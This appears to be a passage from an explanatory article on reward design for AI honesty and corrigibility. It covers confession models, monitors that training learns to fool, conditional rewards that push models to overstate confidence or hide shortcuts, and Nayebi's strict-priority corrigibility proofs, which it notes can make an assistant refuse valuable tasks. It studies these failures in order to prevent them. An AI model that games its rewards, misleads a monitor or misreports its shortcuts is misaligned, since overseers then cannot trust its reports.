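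Barak and colleagues use the same model for the answer and the confession partly for this reason. While confessing, the model has access to the internal calculations behind its answer, including any it didn't write down. They haven't yet measured how much this improves confessions.

A separate model protects the answer only while its output does not affect the answer's reward. If a developer penalises answers that the second model flags as dishonest, training again rewards the first model for writing answers that the second will misjudge.

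### Paying for one thing only after another

A developer can also make one reward conditional on another. Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only if they were correct, which stopped their model from earning the length reward with wrong answers.

Applying the same condition to a confidence reward would encourage the model to misstate its confidence. Suppose the trivia model earns 1 − (1 − c)² for a stated confidence of c, but only if its answer is right. A wrong answer then earns zero at any stated confidence, so the model maximizes its reward by always claiming certainty. The Brier score rewards truthful confidence reports only if the developer applies it to wrong answers as well.

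The condition could instead be that the answer is a serious attempt. Suppose a program rejects "Atlantis" because it isn't a real city, and a rejected output earns 0. If the Brier score has a weight of 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08, so a rejected output still earns more. The developer can fix this by adding 2 to the reward for every accepted output, which raises the serious answer's expected reward to 1.92. Adding a constant to a score the model always receives wouldn't change its incentives, but here the constant determines whether passing the check earns more than failing it.

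The condition works only against evasions the program detects. If the model names Paris as the capital of Australia with a confidence of 0, it passes the check and earns 2, more than the serious answer earns. A condition that depends on the model's own report would be worse. If a developer rewarded a task only when the model reported no shortcuts, the model would lose its entire task reward by admitting to one.

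### Strict priority

Under strict priority, a lower objective can decide between two actions only if they tie on every higher one. If the trivia model's confidence score comes first, the model should answer "Atlantis" whenever it is at all unsure, but if correctness comes first, it should give its best answer and then an honest confidence.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this idea to an assistant that people need to be able to switch off. The assistant's five objectives, in order of priority, are deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing its task. It still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights α₁ to α₅ are far enough apart that success on the lower objectives can't make up for failure on the higher ones.

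For example, the reward for truthfulness is 1 if everything the assistant states is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie lowers the weighted truthfulness term by 2α₃. The reward for avoiding irreversible changes varies by at most 1, and the task reward lies between −B and B. A lie can therefore raise the sum of these two lower-priority terms by at most α₄ + 2Bα₅. If B is 10 and α₃, α₄ and α₅ are 60, 50 and 1, a lie reduces the truthfulness term by 120 and raises the other two by at most 70 in total.

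This works because every lie gets the same large penalty. A Brier score can't get strict priority this way, because its penalty for a small enough lie is almost zero, whatever the score's weight. Nayebi's proof likewise needs a minimum penalty for irreversible changes.

The guarantee for a single decision allows for errors in the rewards, but only very small ones. Nayebi proves that if the assistant's learned total is never off by more than ε, and it maximises that total perfectly, the chance of a violation is at most

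4ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where each Δ is a margin by which a failure costs more than it can gain. In the example, the margin for lying is 120 − 70 = 50. With first and second weights of 120 and 70, and a minimum penalty for irreversible changes of half the maximum, the other margins are 50 and 5. The total can vary by 500 points, but an error of just 1 point raises the limit to 96%, which guarantees almost nothing. Larger weights don't necessarily help, because they also magnify errors in the rewards they multiply.

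The guarantee for many decisions is narrower still. It requires every margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The weights are in descending order, so M is more than 4α₄, while the margin for irreversible changes is less than α₄. That margin can be large enough only if γ is below 1/9, which means the assistant values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of an immediate one. An assistant with a higher γ might accept a violation now for later rewards.

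Even when the guarantee holds, strict priority can make an assistant less useful. In the single-decision case, the best assistant always waits for a person's approval, so someone has to review everything it proposes. It also refuses any valuable task that requires even a slightly larger irreversible change than waiting or doing nothing.
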